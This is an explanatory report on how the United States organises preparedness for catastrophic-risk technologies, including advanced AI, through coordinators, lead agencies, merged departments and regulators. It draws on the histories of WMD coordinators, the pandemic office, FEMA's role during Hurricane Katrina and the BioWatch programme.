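# Central Federal Authority for Preparedness Against Catastrophic-Risk Technologies

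## What is a central preparedness authority?

A central preparedness authority is a public body that prepares a country for emergencies too large for ordinary police, fire and medical services. American bodies of this kind have dealt with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons for decades, and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is a newer concern. The practical question for each of these technologies is who has planned for an emergency before it happens and who may give orders when it does.

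*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical company whose newest AI system does much of its research, so that each improvement speeds up the next. Some employees fear for national security but do not know whom in government to contact, or whether anyone there would take them seriously. The paper acknowledges that this scenario rests on assumptions about AI progress that researchers dispute. The lack of a government contact is a more ordinary problem, which a government could fix quickly. The paper also notes that the National Preparedness Report, the federal government's regular account of how ready the country is, had left out AI.

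### The terms

A catastrophic-risk technology is one whose misuse or failure could cause mass casualties or damage that ordinary emergency services cannot contain. The term has no legal standing. Its closest equivalent in federal law is in a passage that Congress added to Title 6 (Domestic Security) of the U.S. Code in 2022, which defines a "catastrophic incident" as any natural or man-made disaster that causes extraordinary casualties, damage or disruption. The passage's examples of global catastrophic threats include pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid strikes, and intentional or accidental threats from emerging technologies, but it does not mention AI by name.

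Weapons of mass destruction (WMD) are a narrower class consisting of nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons. One definition in the U.S. Code covers any weapon or device that is intended to kill or seriously injure a significant number of people, or capable of doing so, through toxic chemicals, a disease organism or radiation. Because this definition depends on the physical agent that causes the harm, an AI model that helped someone make nerve gas would not itself be a WMD. Neither would an AI system that disabled hospital networks, even if many patients died.

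Preparedness means planning, staffing, stockpiling, training and running practice exercises before an emergency. Prevention stops the emergency from happening, response saves lives and property once it has begun, and recovery rebuilds afterwards. For example, storing vaccine is preparedness, keeping the pathogen locked in its laboratory is prevention, and vaccinating a city during an outbreak is response.

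Official usage is less consistent. Under the White House's *Presidential Policy Directive 8* (2011), which set up a national system of preparedness plans, preparedness means building the capability to prevent, protect, mitigate (lessen the damage), respond and recover. "Prevention" there refers only to terrorism, and for planning purposes only to imminent threats. A disaster caused by a malfunctioning AI system would therefore fall outside prevention planning. It would come under protection, which covers man-made disasters generally, or under response. Wasil and colleagues, by contrast, count preventing an AI emergency as part of preparing for one. In September 2026 Cameron Hamilton, who heads the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), redefined "emergency management". According to Gardner's *A Redefinition of “Emergency Management” Could Upend FEMA’s Mission* (2026), it now means the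 strategic coordination of emergency services to protect life, property and continuity of operations. The new definition does not mention preparing beforehand. These differences matter because agencies use the definitions to decide who is responsible for a problem.

### Five functions

"Centralising" preparedness can mean giving one body any of at least five functions: assessing threats, writing plans, controlling budgets, directing agencies, and ordering private parties to act. A body can have one of these functions without the others.

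The officials who assess threats determine what the rest of the government prepares for. Under the 2022 law, the Secretary of Homeland Security and the FEMA administrator coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic risk with officials from sixteen other parts of the government, from the FBI to NASA. *Executive Order 14239* (2025) made a different official, the President's national security adviser, responsible for coordinating a National Risk Register, which is to quantify "natural and malign" risks to infrastructure. On a plain reading, an accident with an AI system is neither natural nor malign, so the register could exclude it even if the assessment includes it.

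Assessors must also decide how speculative a danger can be and still warrant a plan. The White House's *National Resilience Strategy* (2026) calls for realistic assessments in place of "extreme, speculative, or fantastical scenarios". Wasil and colleagues consider plausibility enough, because scientists may not agree about an AI danger until it is very close.

Planning turns an assessment into assigned tasks. The White House's 2011 directive called for national planning frameworks covering prevention, protection, mitigation, response and recovery. Each framework was to have an operational plan listing the critical tasks, who does them, and the people and supplies they need. Departments then write their own plans where necessary. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Policy Directive 8 and the National Preparedness System*, a briefing for members of Congress, anticipated that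 the frameworks would assign federal roles in each area. A central body might write all these plans itself, or it might only set the format and collect what others write, which is a much weaker position.

A central authority controls budgets if it decides what other agencies spend on readiness, or can at least block spending requests that neglect it. It is far more common for an authority to only advise on spending. The directive requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to deliver a yearly preparedness report in time to inform the President's budget, and the risk register is also supposed to inform federal budget priorities, but neither arrangement gives anyone the power to move money between departments.

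Directing agencies requires directive authority, the legal power to give orders rather than only convene or advise. The 2011 directive creates very little of this authority. The Secretary of Homeland Security coordinates, but the Attorney General and the FBI keep control of domestic counterterrorism, the Secretary of Defense keeps command of the armed forces, and other agency heads keep their existing legal powers. Below the President, the system therefore depends on agencies agreeing, and disputes over matters the directive covers go to the President through the homeland security adviser.

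Ordering private parties to act is different in kind, because an official needs a legal basis, usually a statute, to compel a company or citizen. Some of the relevant powers are emergency powers, available only after an official declares or finds that an emergency exists. Without a legal basis, the government can only ask, so a body that knows a great deal about a dangerous model and has a good plan ready could still be unable to make the owner switch it off. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, described information sharing between AI companies and the government as voluntary and already running into difficulties. It recommended that officials draw up a scheme for compulsory sharing and testing in case the voluntary one fails.

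### Five forms

A coordinator is an official who brings agencies together but does not command them. Newspapers call this official a "czar". The Congressional Research Service's *The Debate Over Selected Presidential Assistants and Advisors* (2014) recorded that some people use the word as shorthand for a long title and others use it to suggest that power is moving into the White House; political scientists generally use it to mean White House policy coordination, or an appointee's intense focus on one very large issue. A coordinator's influence comes mostly from closeness to the President.

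A task force brings several agencies together, often for a limited time, while its members still report to their own departments. One example is the Super Intelligence Force, which the White House announced on 4 October 2026 and which is chaired by the Director of National Intelligence. Another is the working group on AI and national security that CNAS proposed, to be led jointly by the White House science office and the National Security Council.

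A lead agency is the one named in advance to direct the government's work on one kind of emergency while others support it. FEMA leads when the President declares a disaster under the Stafford Act, the main federal disaster-relief law. Much of FEMA's work is arranging for other agencies to act, and the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA’s Role in Federal Management of Non-Stafford Act Incidents* (2026) likens it to a "concierge" for the federal government's resources. The President or the Secretary of Homeland Security can also give FEMA jobs outside the Act, and it took on eleven of these in 2022 and 2023. For AI risks, CNAS would give the interagency lead to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office that evaluates AI models.

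A merged department puts formerly separate agencies under one secretary, who can give them orders and propose a single budget. The Department of Homeland Security, which took in FEMA in 2003, is an American example. The secretary cannot command organizations outside the department, and many of those matter in a catastrophe, including the armed forces and the public health service.

A regulator makes rules for an industry, inspects companies, and can order them to stop. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, licenses civilian reactors and stations inspectors at power plants. Wasil and colleagues suggested a similar arrangement for inspectors at companies whose AI systems are relevant to national security.

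The usual division of functions looks roughly like this, though Congress or a President can depart from it in any given case.

| Form | Assess threats | Write plans | Control budgets | Direct agencies | Order private parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | Gathers agencies' assessments | Oversees; agencies write | Advises | No | No |
| Task force | Jointly | Jointly | No | No; members direct their own staff | No |
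| Lead agency | For its kind of emergency | For its kind of emergency | Its own | Assigns tasks within an agreed plan | Only under its own statutes |
| Merged department | Yes | Yes | Its components' | Its components | Only under its own statutes |
| Regulator | For its industry | Requires companies to have them | Its own | No | Yes, within its statute |

Anyone who proposes to put "one body in charge" of AI emergencies has to specify which functions that body would get, and from whom. The AI emergency preparedness unit that Wasil and colleagues recommend would forecast dangerous capabilities, coordinate with other departments, and alert national security advisers in a crisis. These duties are substantial, but as described they include no power to command anyone.

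### What "accountable" means

An accountable body has a named official at its head, a duty set by law, and someone able to question and remove that official.

Naming one responsible official matters because officials can easily shed a responsibility that everyone shares. The White House's 2011 directive made preparedness the shared responsibility of every level of government, the private and non-profit sectors and individual citizens, and it made each department head with a role responsible for that department's efforts. This reasonably describes who has to help, but it is less useful to a Senate committee deciding whom to summon after a failure. Even a post that exists in law can lack a confirmed holder for a long time. The Senate confirmed Cameron Hamilton as FEMA administrator on 7 August 2026, by 51 votes to 47 in a batch of 74 nominees, making him the agency's first confirmed head in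 President Trump's second term (Sobhani, Patton and Mertyris, 2026, *Senate Confirms Cameron Hamilton as FEMA Administrator*).

A duty set by law survives a change of President. Congress put the national preparedness goal and system into statute, as the Congressional Research Service's *National Preparedness Policy* explains, so a President can change how agencies carry them out but cannot abolish them without Congress. Presidential directives are easier to undo. The 2011 directive rescinded one from 2003, and the White House's March 2025 order listed the 2011 directive for review and possible repeal.

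Congressional committees can question officials, but the President can dismiss most of those in the executive branch. Congress can remove one only by impeachment. Hamilton was answerable to both Congress and the President, who wanted different answers from him. As FEMA's interim chief in the spring of 2025, he wrote a memo titled "Abolishing FEMA", then told Congress that he favoured keeping the agency, which put him publicly at odds with the President and the Secretary of Homeland Security. The administration pushed him out within a day, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s FEMA Pick Aimed to ‘Radically’ Shrink Disaster Agency* (2026). White House advisers are answerable mainly to the President, because the President can appoint them without a Senate vote and they seldom testify.

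### States and the federal government

In the United States, the states and the federal government share emergency work. States hold general police powers, meaning broad authority to protect health, safety and order, which allow a governor to order an evacuation or a quarantine. The federal government has only the powers that the Constitution grants it, including national defence, the regulation of interstate commerce, and taxing and spending. In an emergency it supplies money, specialists and powers that reach across state lines. The Congressional Research Service quotes a saying among emergency managers that disaster responses are "locally executed, state managed, and federally supported." The Trump administration wants the states to do more. Its 2026 strategy would concentrate federal effort on events that threaten national security, the economy, public health and safety, or infrastructure,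 and that no state can manage alone or no private company can coordinate independently. It is doubtful that the states can do more. *'Batshit Insane'*, a Common Dreams article hostile to the administration, cites a FEMA report which found that state disaster agencies are typically short of staff and money. A governor may have the legal power to evacuate a city but no staff who can work out what an AI system is doing to its power supply.

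### Why AI is a hard case

Private companies build and own most frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), whereas the government owns the country's nuclear weapons. CNAS found that technical expertise is concentrated in a handful of companies and that the government is trying to catch up. The companies lack national security expertise and have little commercial reason to manage risks on the country's behalf. A federal body assessing these models has to rely heavily on what their owners choose to disclose.

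AI also changes quickly. The 2022 law requires a report on global catastrophic risk every ten years, and the White House's 2025 order requires a review of the risk register at least every four years. CNAS argues that AI advances far faster than the traditional policy cycle, and that waiting for comprehensive evidence is dangerous because safeguards take time to develop.

Finally, some of these technologies can spread widely. Highly enriched uranium is scarce and very hard to make, but an AI model's weights, its trained parameters, are computer files. A developer may publish them, producing an open-weight model that anyone with suitable hardware can copy and run, or a thief may take them. Wasil and colleagues warned that a leak or theft of a powerful model's weights could significantly undermine the government's ability to respond. Ordering the original developer to shut the model down would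 not affect the copies.

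## Has a White House coordinator been enough for weapons of mass destruction?

Putting one White House official over scattered WMD programmes has mostly not been enough to pull them together. Presidents, Congress and expert commissions have tried it repeatedly since the late 1990s. It is the easiest kind of centralisation because agencies keep their staff, money and legal powers. The first of these coordinators could advise agencies but could not make them change course. Congress later wrote two such posts into law, but both stood empty for long stretches because the President at the time did not fill them.

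### Two departments in the same cities

A training programme for city emergency crews shows the problems the coordinators faced. Terrorists bombed the World Trade Center in 1993 and a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995, the same year that attackers released nerve agent in the Tokyo subway. Congress worried that the firefighters, police and paramedics who would arrive first did not know how to deal with a chemical, biological or nuclear attack. The Defense Against Weapons of Mass Destruction Act of 1996, usually called Nunn-Lugar-Domenici after its Senate sponsors, made the Department of Defense the lead agency for preparing them. The department picked the 120 largest cities and offered each about a week of training in six courses, from a four-hour awareness class to an eight-hour course on commanding an incident. Each city could also borrow $300,000 worth of equipment. The people who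 took the courses were supposed to teach their colleagues.

Earlier in 1996, however, Congress had passed another Act that let the Attorney General train metropolitan fire and ambulance crews for terrorist attacks. The Justice Department built a 16-hour course, first for 120 cities and counties and later for 255. FEMA had courses too. In *Combating Terrorism* (2000), Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office), compared the Defense, Justice and FEMA training. It reported that Defense had trained about 19,000 people in 67 cities for about $67 million, and Justice about 44,000 people for $10 million. (The headcounts are not comparable, because Justice also counted people its trainees later taught.) Both departments had already trained people in 16 of the same cities, and both planned to cover the same 120. Some state and local officials said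 that with so many federal organisations involved they could not tell which was in charge. Others complained that the two programmes had bypassed the states' emergency agencies and so missed responders such as the state police.

In a later report in the same series, from November 2000, GAO concluded that the specialised federal teams that would travel to an attack did not duplicate one another, since each had capabilities the others lacked. But no national strategy set out what the teams were supposed to achieve together, so agencies had no coherent way to work out how much to spend on them.

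An interagency group was already supposed to coordinate the city programme. In 1998, GAO judged that the group was valuable for sharing information but had limited success in influencing the programme's design. For example, the group disapproved of how Defense was assessing the 120 cities' needs, but GAO recorded that the group never produced an acceptable alternative. Nobody used a threat and risk assessment to decide what the cities needed or how much preparation would be enough.

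### A national coordinator, and proposals for a stronger one

President Clinton created a national coordinator for security, infrastructure protection and counter-terrorism in May 1998. According to a White House fact sheet, the coordinator would work inside the National Security Council, report to the President through the national security adviser, write an annual Security Preparedness Report, and lead work on guidelines for managing a crisis. The coordinator would "provide advice" on spending. The public summary of the White House's *Presidential Decision Directive-62* (1998) shows that little else changed. The directive reaffirmed the roles that a 1995 directive had given the FBI and FEMA. The FBI would lead "crisis management" and FEMA "consequence management", meaning roughly that the FBI would deal with the attack and the attackers, and FEMA with the damage.

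There was a lot of spending to coordinate. *Combating Terrorism*, Gebicke's June 1999 testimony to Congress for GAO, put the President's latest request for combating terrorism at about $10 billion, including about $1.4 billion for dealing with WMD. Yet nearly two years after the directive, Defense and Justice were still planning to train the same 120 cities.

The remedy then under way was to transfer Defense's city training programme to Justice in October 2000. Justice owed Congress a transfer plan by mid-December 1999 but had not issued it by March 2000, and it meant to keep delivering both courses in the meantime. Justice had also set up another interagency forum, the National Domestic Preparedness Office, because local responders had asked for a single point of contact. In May 2000, Congress was considering a bill to create a central Office of Terrorism Preparedness. GAO thought the bill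 would address the fragmentation, but warned that the proposed office might overlap with Justice's new one.

Two commissions wanted a more powerful official. The Deutch Commission's *Combating Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1999) came from a panel chaired by John Deutch, a former CIA director, with Senator Arlen Specter as vice chairman. According to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, 96 agencies shared responsibility for stopping the spread of these weapons. The panel complained, in the Arms Control Association's summary, that officials too often put non-proliferation behind other foreign policy interests, and that important programmes at Defense and Energy had languished for lack of senior attention. It proposed a National Director for Combating Proliferation, who would sit on the National Security Council staff and chair a council of the agencies involved.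 Spaulding (1999), in *The Deutch Commission Report*, an overview by the panel's executive director, called for "sustained leadership at the top" and a structure able to set policies and objectives. But the new director would still have reported to the national security adviser, whose job includes weighing proliferation against every other foreign policy interest, so it is hard to see how the change would have stopped non-proliferation from being put behind those interests.

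Congress had also set up a panel on domestic preparedness, the Gilmore Commission, under Governor James Gilmore of Virginia. GAO noted in April 2000 that the panel's first report had found many of the same problems as GAO's own auditors: weak analysis of the threat, poorly managed programmes and too little coordination. In its second report, at the end of 2000, the panel proposed a national office for combating terrorism in the White House, with a Senate-confirmed director. Confirmation gives Congress a say in who holds the job and a stronger claim to that person's testimony. It also makes the job less attractive to a President, who can get advice from staff without giving Congress either power.

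### The coordinator Congress required in 2007

In August 2007, Congress created a United States Coordinator for the Prevention of Weapons of Mass Destruction Proliferation and Terrorism, as part of a law carrying out recommendations of the 9/11 Commission. The U.S. Code chapter *Preventing Weapons of Mass Destruction Proliferation and Terrorism* (2020) sets out the office's terms. The Senate had to confirm both the coordinator and a deputy, and neither could hold any other federal post. The coordinator would be the President's principal adviser on preventing such proliferation and terrorism, write a strategy with measurable targets for each department, lead coordination between agencies and evaluate their work. The coordinator also had to oversee a "comprehensive and coordinated budget" and report to Congress each year when the President submitted the budget. The law specified that placing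 the office in the White House must not affect congressional committees' access to its papers and staff.

On paper this was much stronger than the 1998 post, but the coordinator still could not give an agency an order. The coordinator could borrow an agency's staff only if the head of that agency agreed. The law listed the programmes that came under the office, and adding a similar one required the agreement of both the coordinator and the agency head, so a department could keep a new programme to itself by refusing. The post also dealt with prevention, which meant securing weapons material abroad and stopping smugglers, and did not cover the training of city crews, which had been the concern in 1996.

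President George W. Bush signed the law but did not appoint a coordinator. In June 2008, Nukes of Hazard (2008), a blog on nuclear policy, quoted his administration's explanation that the post was "unnecessary given extensive coordination and synchronization mechanisms that now exist". The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an advocacy group, replied that the government badly needed a senior official with direct access to the President.

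The best evidence on who was right comes from a commission that the same law created, led by former senators Bob Graham and Jim Talent. For its 2008 report, *World at Risk*, the commission asked White House officials how they spent their time. The deputy national security adviser for counterterrorism estimated that WMD terrorism alone took up roughly 15 percent of his working time, and he gave the same figure for the senior director for counterproliferation. He later added that some officials on the Homeland Security Council, a parallel White House body, worked only on WMD. So the administration was right that people were coordinating the work, but the senior officials did it alongside other duties. No one who oversaw all the committees and working groups was accountable for the result. The commission wanted the next President to name a principal White House adviser on WMD.

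Ploughshares' *President names WMD czar* reported President Obama's choice of coordinator, Gary Samore, less than a week into his presidency. But Samore did not take the office that Congress had designed. The Arms Control Association (2009) listed him as White House Coordinator for Arms Control and WMD Terrorism, a staff job that needed no Senate vote. The Counter Extremism Project's biographical page, *Gary Samore*, describes his duties in nearly the same words as the 2007 law, including "principal advisor to the President", but adds arms control. He served for four years and was also the American "sherpa", or chief negotiator, for the Nuclear Security Summits of 2010 and 2012.

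Obama got the adviser he wanted without the conditions Congress had attached. Samore did not hold the statutory office, so on a plain reading its duties, including the yearly report to Congress, did not apply to him. The rule that the coordinator must work full-time on WMD did not apply either, and the job soon grew. Collina reported in *White House Fills Expanded WMD Post* that Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall, who succeeded Samore in 2013, took over his subjects together with defence policy. Officials said the change would improve coordination between related issues, and it may have, but it also moved the post back towards the arrangement that the Graham-Talent commission had criticised, in which a senior official handles WMD among many other things.

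In January 2010, a year after Samore's appointment, the commission published a report card that gave the government an F for the country's ability to respond to a biological attack quickly enough to prevent mass casualties. Appointing a coordinator for preventing WMD had done little to change preparedness. This was hardly Samore's fault, because other officials were responsible for medical stockpiles and vaccines.

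### The same pattern in biology

In 2015, the Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense tried to solve the problem of rank by proposing to put the Vice President in charge of the country's defences against biological attacks and natural outbreaks. A Vice President outranks every cabinet secretary and has a direct line to the President, so other departments would find it hard to ignore one. The panel later became the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense. In its *National Blueprint for Biodefense* (2024), the commission thanked the White House and Congress for taking up many of its earlier recommendations. It evidently still saw a need for stronger leadership, because the first recommendation in its *Congressional Hearing Handbook* (2024) was to "reinforce White House leadership".

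After COVID-19, Congress created the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy in December 2022. The President appoints its director without a Senate vote, although an assistant secretary who covers similar subjects at the health department, several steps lower, does need one. Under the U.S. Code section *Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy*, the director advises the President, sits on the National Security Council and the Domestic Policy Council, and coordinates federal preparation for biological threats. This coordination includes overseeing drills, reviewing what went wrong in past responses and following up on the findings, and overseeing efforts to develop and supply vaccines, drugs and other medical products. The director must also appoint a liaison to the affected industries within ten days of the start of a federal response to a biological threat to national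 security.

The law refers to giving "strategic direction" to the heads of departments, but its other provisions grant less authority than that phrase suggests. Agencies are "authorized" but not required to give the director information. The office can hire at most 25 people and, like the 2007 coordinator, can borrow others only with their agency's consent. The director consults the White House budget office but cannot approve or reject agencies' spending plans. The law also requires a report to the President and two congressional committees every two years.

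The White House pandemic preparedness office opened in the summer of 2023 and for about eighteen months worked largely as Congress intended. *Trump administration sidelines key pandemic preparedness office*, a March 2025 CNN report by Goodman, described an office of about 20 people that had held regular interagency meetings on bird flu under Paul Friedrichs, a retired general, but that the new administration had not staffed. According to reports in February 2025, the White House had chosen Gerald Parker, a former head of the Army's infectious disease institute, to run the office. He resigned within months, according to STAT's *Top White House pandemic preparedness official resigns, officials say*. Accounts differ on whether he was ever formally its director; Think Global Health wrote in mid-2025 that the office had been without a director since the inauguration.

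NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely* reports that by July 2026 the office had been empty for about a year. During that time, the country had a record measles outbreak and an Ebola epidemic was growing in the Democratic Republic of Congo. The White House had just brought in one official, Sara Brenner, on loan from the health department. NOTUS put the office's peak staff at 15, lower than CNN's figure. A spokesperson said that three White House councils were "together handling pandemic preparedness functions". The Bush administration gave a similar reason in 2008 for leaving the WMD post vacant.

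The former officials who spoke to NOTUS thought one person was far too few. Most spoke anonymously and some had worked in the system they were defending, which is reason to discount their view somewhat, and nobody can say how the outbreaks would have gone with a full office. The officials' more specific complaints are harder to dismiss. The office's playbook for outbreaks had gone to the National Security Council when the staff left, and it was unclear whether anyone was following it. A 2025 executive order gave the White House science office between 90 and 180 days to issue new rules for research that could make pathogens more dangerous. A year later the rules had not appeared, and one former official blamed constant turnover among the people responsible.

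KFF's *Key Global Health Positions and Officials in the U.S. Government* still listed Brenner as director of the pandemic office in mid-November 2026. ABC News' *What to know about acting FDA Commissioner Dr. Sara Brenner* (2026) reports that the health secretary named her acting commissioner of the Food and Drug Administration at the end of that month. If she keeps both jobs, she will run the pandemic office and one of the government's largest regulators at the same time. Otherwise, the White House will have to find a new director for an office it has already left empty once.

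This history matters for proposals to copy the office. While the office was still staffed, Akash Wasil's essay *Not Just (Computer) Viruses*, in Georgetown Security Studies Review, recommended it as a model for AI emergencies. Wasil liked its broad view of threats, its drills, its role in clarifying who does what, and above all its closeness to the President. He acknowledged that biological threats are better understood than AI threats and more similar to one another. He did not consider that closeness to the President is worth little if the President loses interest.

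### Law, budgets and attention

Congress has given two other White House coordinators a clearer role in budgets. The director of the Office of National Drug Control Policy, which dates from 1988, reviews what agencies propose to spend on drug control and certifies in writing whether it is adequate. The National Cyber Director, a post created in 2021, reviews agencies' proposed cybersecurity budgets and advises agency heads whether they fit the national strategy. The Senate confirms both officials.

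Neither the drug director nor the cyber director controls agency budgets. The President decides what to request, and Congress decides what to grant. The drug director may transfer drug-control money between agencies, but only a small percentage of it, and only if the heads of the affected agencies agree. Still, the drug director's certificate has more practical effect than general advice, because agencies have to show the director their plans every year and a secretary whose request falls short has to explain a written finding. The cyber director's advice is weaker, since an agency head can ignore it. The WMD coordinator created in 2007 would have had roughly similar budget power. The law told that official to make sure the budget reflected the priority of the threat, and mentioned "other appropriate budgetary authorities", but set out no procedure for agencies to follow. Budget authority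 may well help a coordinator who is in office, but it does nothing to get one appointed. Bush and Obama never filled the statutory office, so the WMD coordinator's power was never tested.

Legislation has been weak protection too. Bush left the coordinator post empty for the last seventeen months of his presidency, although Congress had required it. The 2007 law made the deputy acting coordinator during a vacancy, but the President had to nominate the deputy as well. The pandemic office continued to exist in law through 2025 and 2026, but no one was in it. The statutes did make the vacancies conspicuous. Journalists and advocates could point to an office that Congress had ordered and a President had not filled, whereas a President can drop an ordinary staff job without anyone outside noticing.

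Presidential attention explains the record better. Samore had no statutory office and no budget power, yet he did the job for four years for a President who cared about nuclear security. The pandemic office had staff under President Biden and lost them under President Trump, with no change in the law. This explanation is partly circular, because filling a post is one of the main signs that a President cares about it. It also does not fit the city training programme. Clinton took terrorism seriously enough to create a coordinator and request billions of dollars, but two departments still prepared to teach similar courses in the same cities. Two Acts of Congress had given each department the authority and the money, and a coordinator could only have asked one of them to stop. Ending the overlap meant taking the programme away from one department. Congress did this with whole agencies when it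 created the Department of Homeland Security in 2002.

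## What happened when preparedness agencies were merged?

The head of a merged department can command its agencies, which a White House coordinator cannot do. Presidents and Congress have merged preparedness agencies several times since the 1950s, and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) is by far the largest result. Investigators found serious failures in its response to a hurricane, its detection of biological attacks, and its management of its own WMD office. It is less clear how much the merger caused these failures.

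### From civil defence to FEMA

President Truman set up the Federal Civil Defense Administration in 1950, the year after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. It planned shelters and evacuations, but Congress gave it little money and left most of the work to states and cities. In 1958 President Eisenhower merged the agency with the office that planned industrial production for wartime. Three years later President Kennedy separated the two jobs and moved civil defence to the Pentagon. Other departments handled floods and fires, and by the late 1970s state governors were complaining about having to deal with too many federal agencies after a disaster.

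President Carter created FEMA in 1979 to give governors a single agency to call. It took in civil defence from the Pentagon, disaster relief from the housing department, and federal programmes for flood insurance and fire prevention. FEMA was an independent agency until it joined DHS in 2003 (Congressional Research Service, 2006), and its performance varied a great deal over those years. It responded so slowly when Hurricane Andrew hit Florida in 1992 that some members of Congress wanted to abolish it. President Clinton then appointed James Lee Witt, who had run the emergency agency in Arkansas, and within a few years both parties were praising FEMA.

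### Twenty-two agencies in one department

After the attacks of September 2001, President George W. Bush at first relied on a White House adviser, Tom Ridge, to coordinate homeland security. In June 2002 he asked Congress for a department instead. He argued that as many as a hundred government bodies had some responsibility for homeland security and that nobody had final accountability. One secretary could connect warnings of an attack with work at the border, give states one place to go for help, and stop paying for the same thing twice.

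Congress passed the Homeland Security Act in November 2002, and most of the 22 agencies, which together had about 180,000 employees, moved into the new Department of Homeland Security in March 2003. The largest agencies, including the Customs Service, the immigration service, the Coast Guard and the new airport screening agency, dealt with borders and transport. Preparedness was a small part of the department, and FEMA brought only a few thousand employees. The Justice Department office that trained city emergency crews also moved, which put its courses and FEMA's under one secretary.

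Much of what a WMD emergency would require stayed outside DHS. The FBI kept the investigation of terrorist attacks, the Energy Department kept most of its nuclear weapons specialists, and the armed forces and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention stayed where they were. The national stockpile of emergency drugs moved to DHS in 2003, but Congress returned it to the health department the next year. The homeland security secretary would still have had to negotiate with at least three cabinet colleagues during a biological attack.

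### Hurricane Katrina

Hurricane Katrina struck the Gulf Coast on 29 August 2005, two and a half years after FEMA had joined DHS. It killed more than 1,300 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Says to Scrap FEMA*, and did about $125 billion of damage. Thousands of people in New Orleans waited days for food, water and transport. Forecasters had warned of the storm, and in July 2004 officials had rehearsed for a similar one hitting the same city.

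The House committee that investigated the response found in its report, *A Failure of Initiative*, that FEMA had too few qualified people and had lost a number of its top disaster specialists and senior leaders since 2002. FEMA officials in both Mississippi and Louisiana testified that the shortage had a major effect on federal operations. The committee also drew attention to the separation of preparedness from response. This matters because the people who plan and train with a state before a disaster get to know its officials and its weaknesses, and different people arriving afterwards would have to start from nothing.

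The timing complicates this second finding. DHS had begun moving preparedness grants away from FEMA before Katrina, but it completed the split only in October 2005, under a plan that Secretary Michael Chertoff had announced in July. FEMA was therefore partway through another reorganisation when the storm hit, and some of the confusion may have come from the transition rather than from the structure DHS planned.

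A Senate committee, the only bipartisan panel to investigate according to the Los Angeles Times, criticized the people in charge more harshly. American City & County's *Senate Homeland Security Committee* quoted Senator Joseph Lieberman's criticism that FEMA had gone more than a year with 15 percent of its posts vacant and was led by political appointees who mostly lacked emergency management experience. A President can make poor appointments to an independent agency just as easily, so these findings are not clear evidence against the merger.

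Tom Davis, the Republican who chaired the House committee, did blame the merger. He wrote in 2006 in the magazine of the Ripon Society, a Republican policy group, that the plan to put FEMA inside DHS had "clearly failed". Chertoff had attributed the failure to uncooperative senior leaders at FEMA. Davis suggested that officials elsewhere in DHS might have undermined FEMA, because the structure gave them reasons to take its functions and resources. Both explanations could be true, since a small agency that is losing staff and influence to its parent department is likely to have resentful leaders.

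According to the Congressional Research Service, members of Congress had introduced nine bills to reorganise emergency management by April 2006, seven of which would have made FEMA independent again. The Senate committee wanted to dissolve FEMA and build a replacement inside DHS. The White House preferred to leave FEMA where it was, and a DHS spokesman said it was time to "stop playing around with the organizational charts" and prepare for the next storm season.

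In October 2006, Congress passed the Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act, which kept FEMA in DHS but gave back most of its preparedness work. The act made FEMA a distinct entity within the department, barred the secretary from substantially reducing its functions, required its administrator to have emergency management experience, and let the administrator advise the President directly.

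### BioWatch

BioWatch is a network of air samplers that DHS created to give early warning of a biological attack. President Bush announced it in his 2003 State of the Union address, little more than a year after anthrax spores sent by mail killed five people. *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Sherman, 2024), GAO testimony to Congress, explains that officials felt an urgent need to deploy something useful even if the technology was immature. They adapted existing air monitors and installed them quickly. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, concluded in 2011 that DHS had not tested the system enough before deploying it.

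Each BioWatch collector draws air through a filter. Someone removes the filter by hand each day, and a public health laboratory tests it for dangerous organisms. WUSF (2015), a Florida public radio station, reported that the process could take up to 36 hours and that BioWatch had an $87 million budget in 2014. By 2024 there were about 600 collectors, most of them outdoors, in more than 30 areas of the country.

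False alarms were the best-known problem. GAO counted 149 between 2003 and 2014, or about one a month, according to Naylor's *U.S. Bioterrorism Detection Program Unreliable, Report Finds*. The Los Angeles Times (2012) reported that some of them led to tense discussions about whether to take emergency measures affecting large numbers of people. But DHS maintained, according to CBS News, that BioWatch had performed more than seven million tests by 2012 without a false positive. The disagreement is probably about definitions. Some of the bacteria that BioWatch looks for live naturally in soil and animals, so a laboratory can correctly find their genetic material on a filter when there has been no attack. The test would be accurate, but a mayor deciding whether to close the subway would reasonably call the result a false alarm.

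GAO's *Biosurveillance* (2015) concluded that DHS "lacks reliable information" about whether BioWatch would detect a real attack. DHS had commissioned several tests of the equipment but had never set performance requirements for judging the results, such as the smallest release of anthrax the system must detect and how often it must succeed. Without such requirements, a test can show how sensitive a collector is but not whether it is sensitive enough. GAO's chief scientist, Timothy Persons, said "You can't claim it works" in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. system to detect bioterrorism can't be counted on, government watchdog finds* (2015). DHS accepted GAO's recommendations but disputed some of the descriptions of its work.

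DHS tried twice to replace BioWatch. It gave up on an automatic version, Generation-3, in April 2014 and began another programme, Biological Detection for the 21st Century, in 2019. GAO's *Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2022) noted that the newer programme's sensors could mistake pollen, soil or diesel exhaust for a biological agent. As of March 2024, DHS had still not shown GAO that it was properly assessing whether the technology was ready before deciding to buy it. BioWatch had by then run for more than twenty years without anyone establishing that it could do its job.

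BioWatch is weaker evidence against merging than Katrina is, because DHS built the system rather than inheriting it from an agency that had been running it well. Political urgency explains the rushed start. But DHS had plenty of time afterwards to decide what the system must be able to do, and it failed to do so even with all the authority in one department.

### The Countering WMD Office

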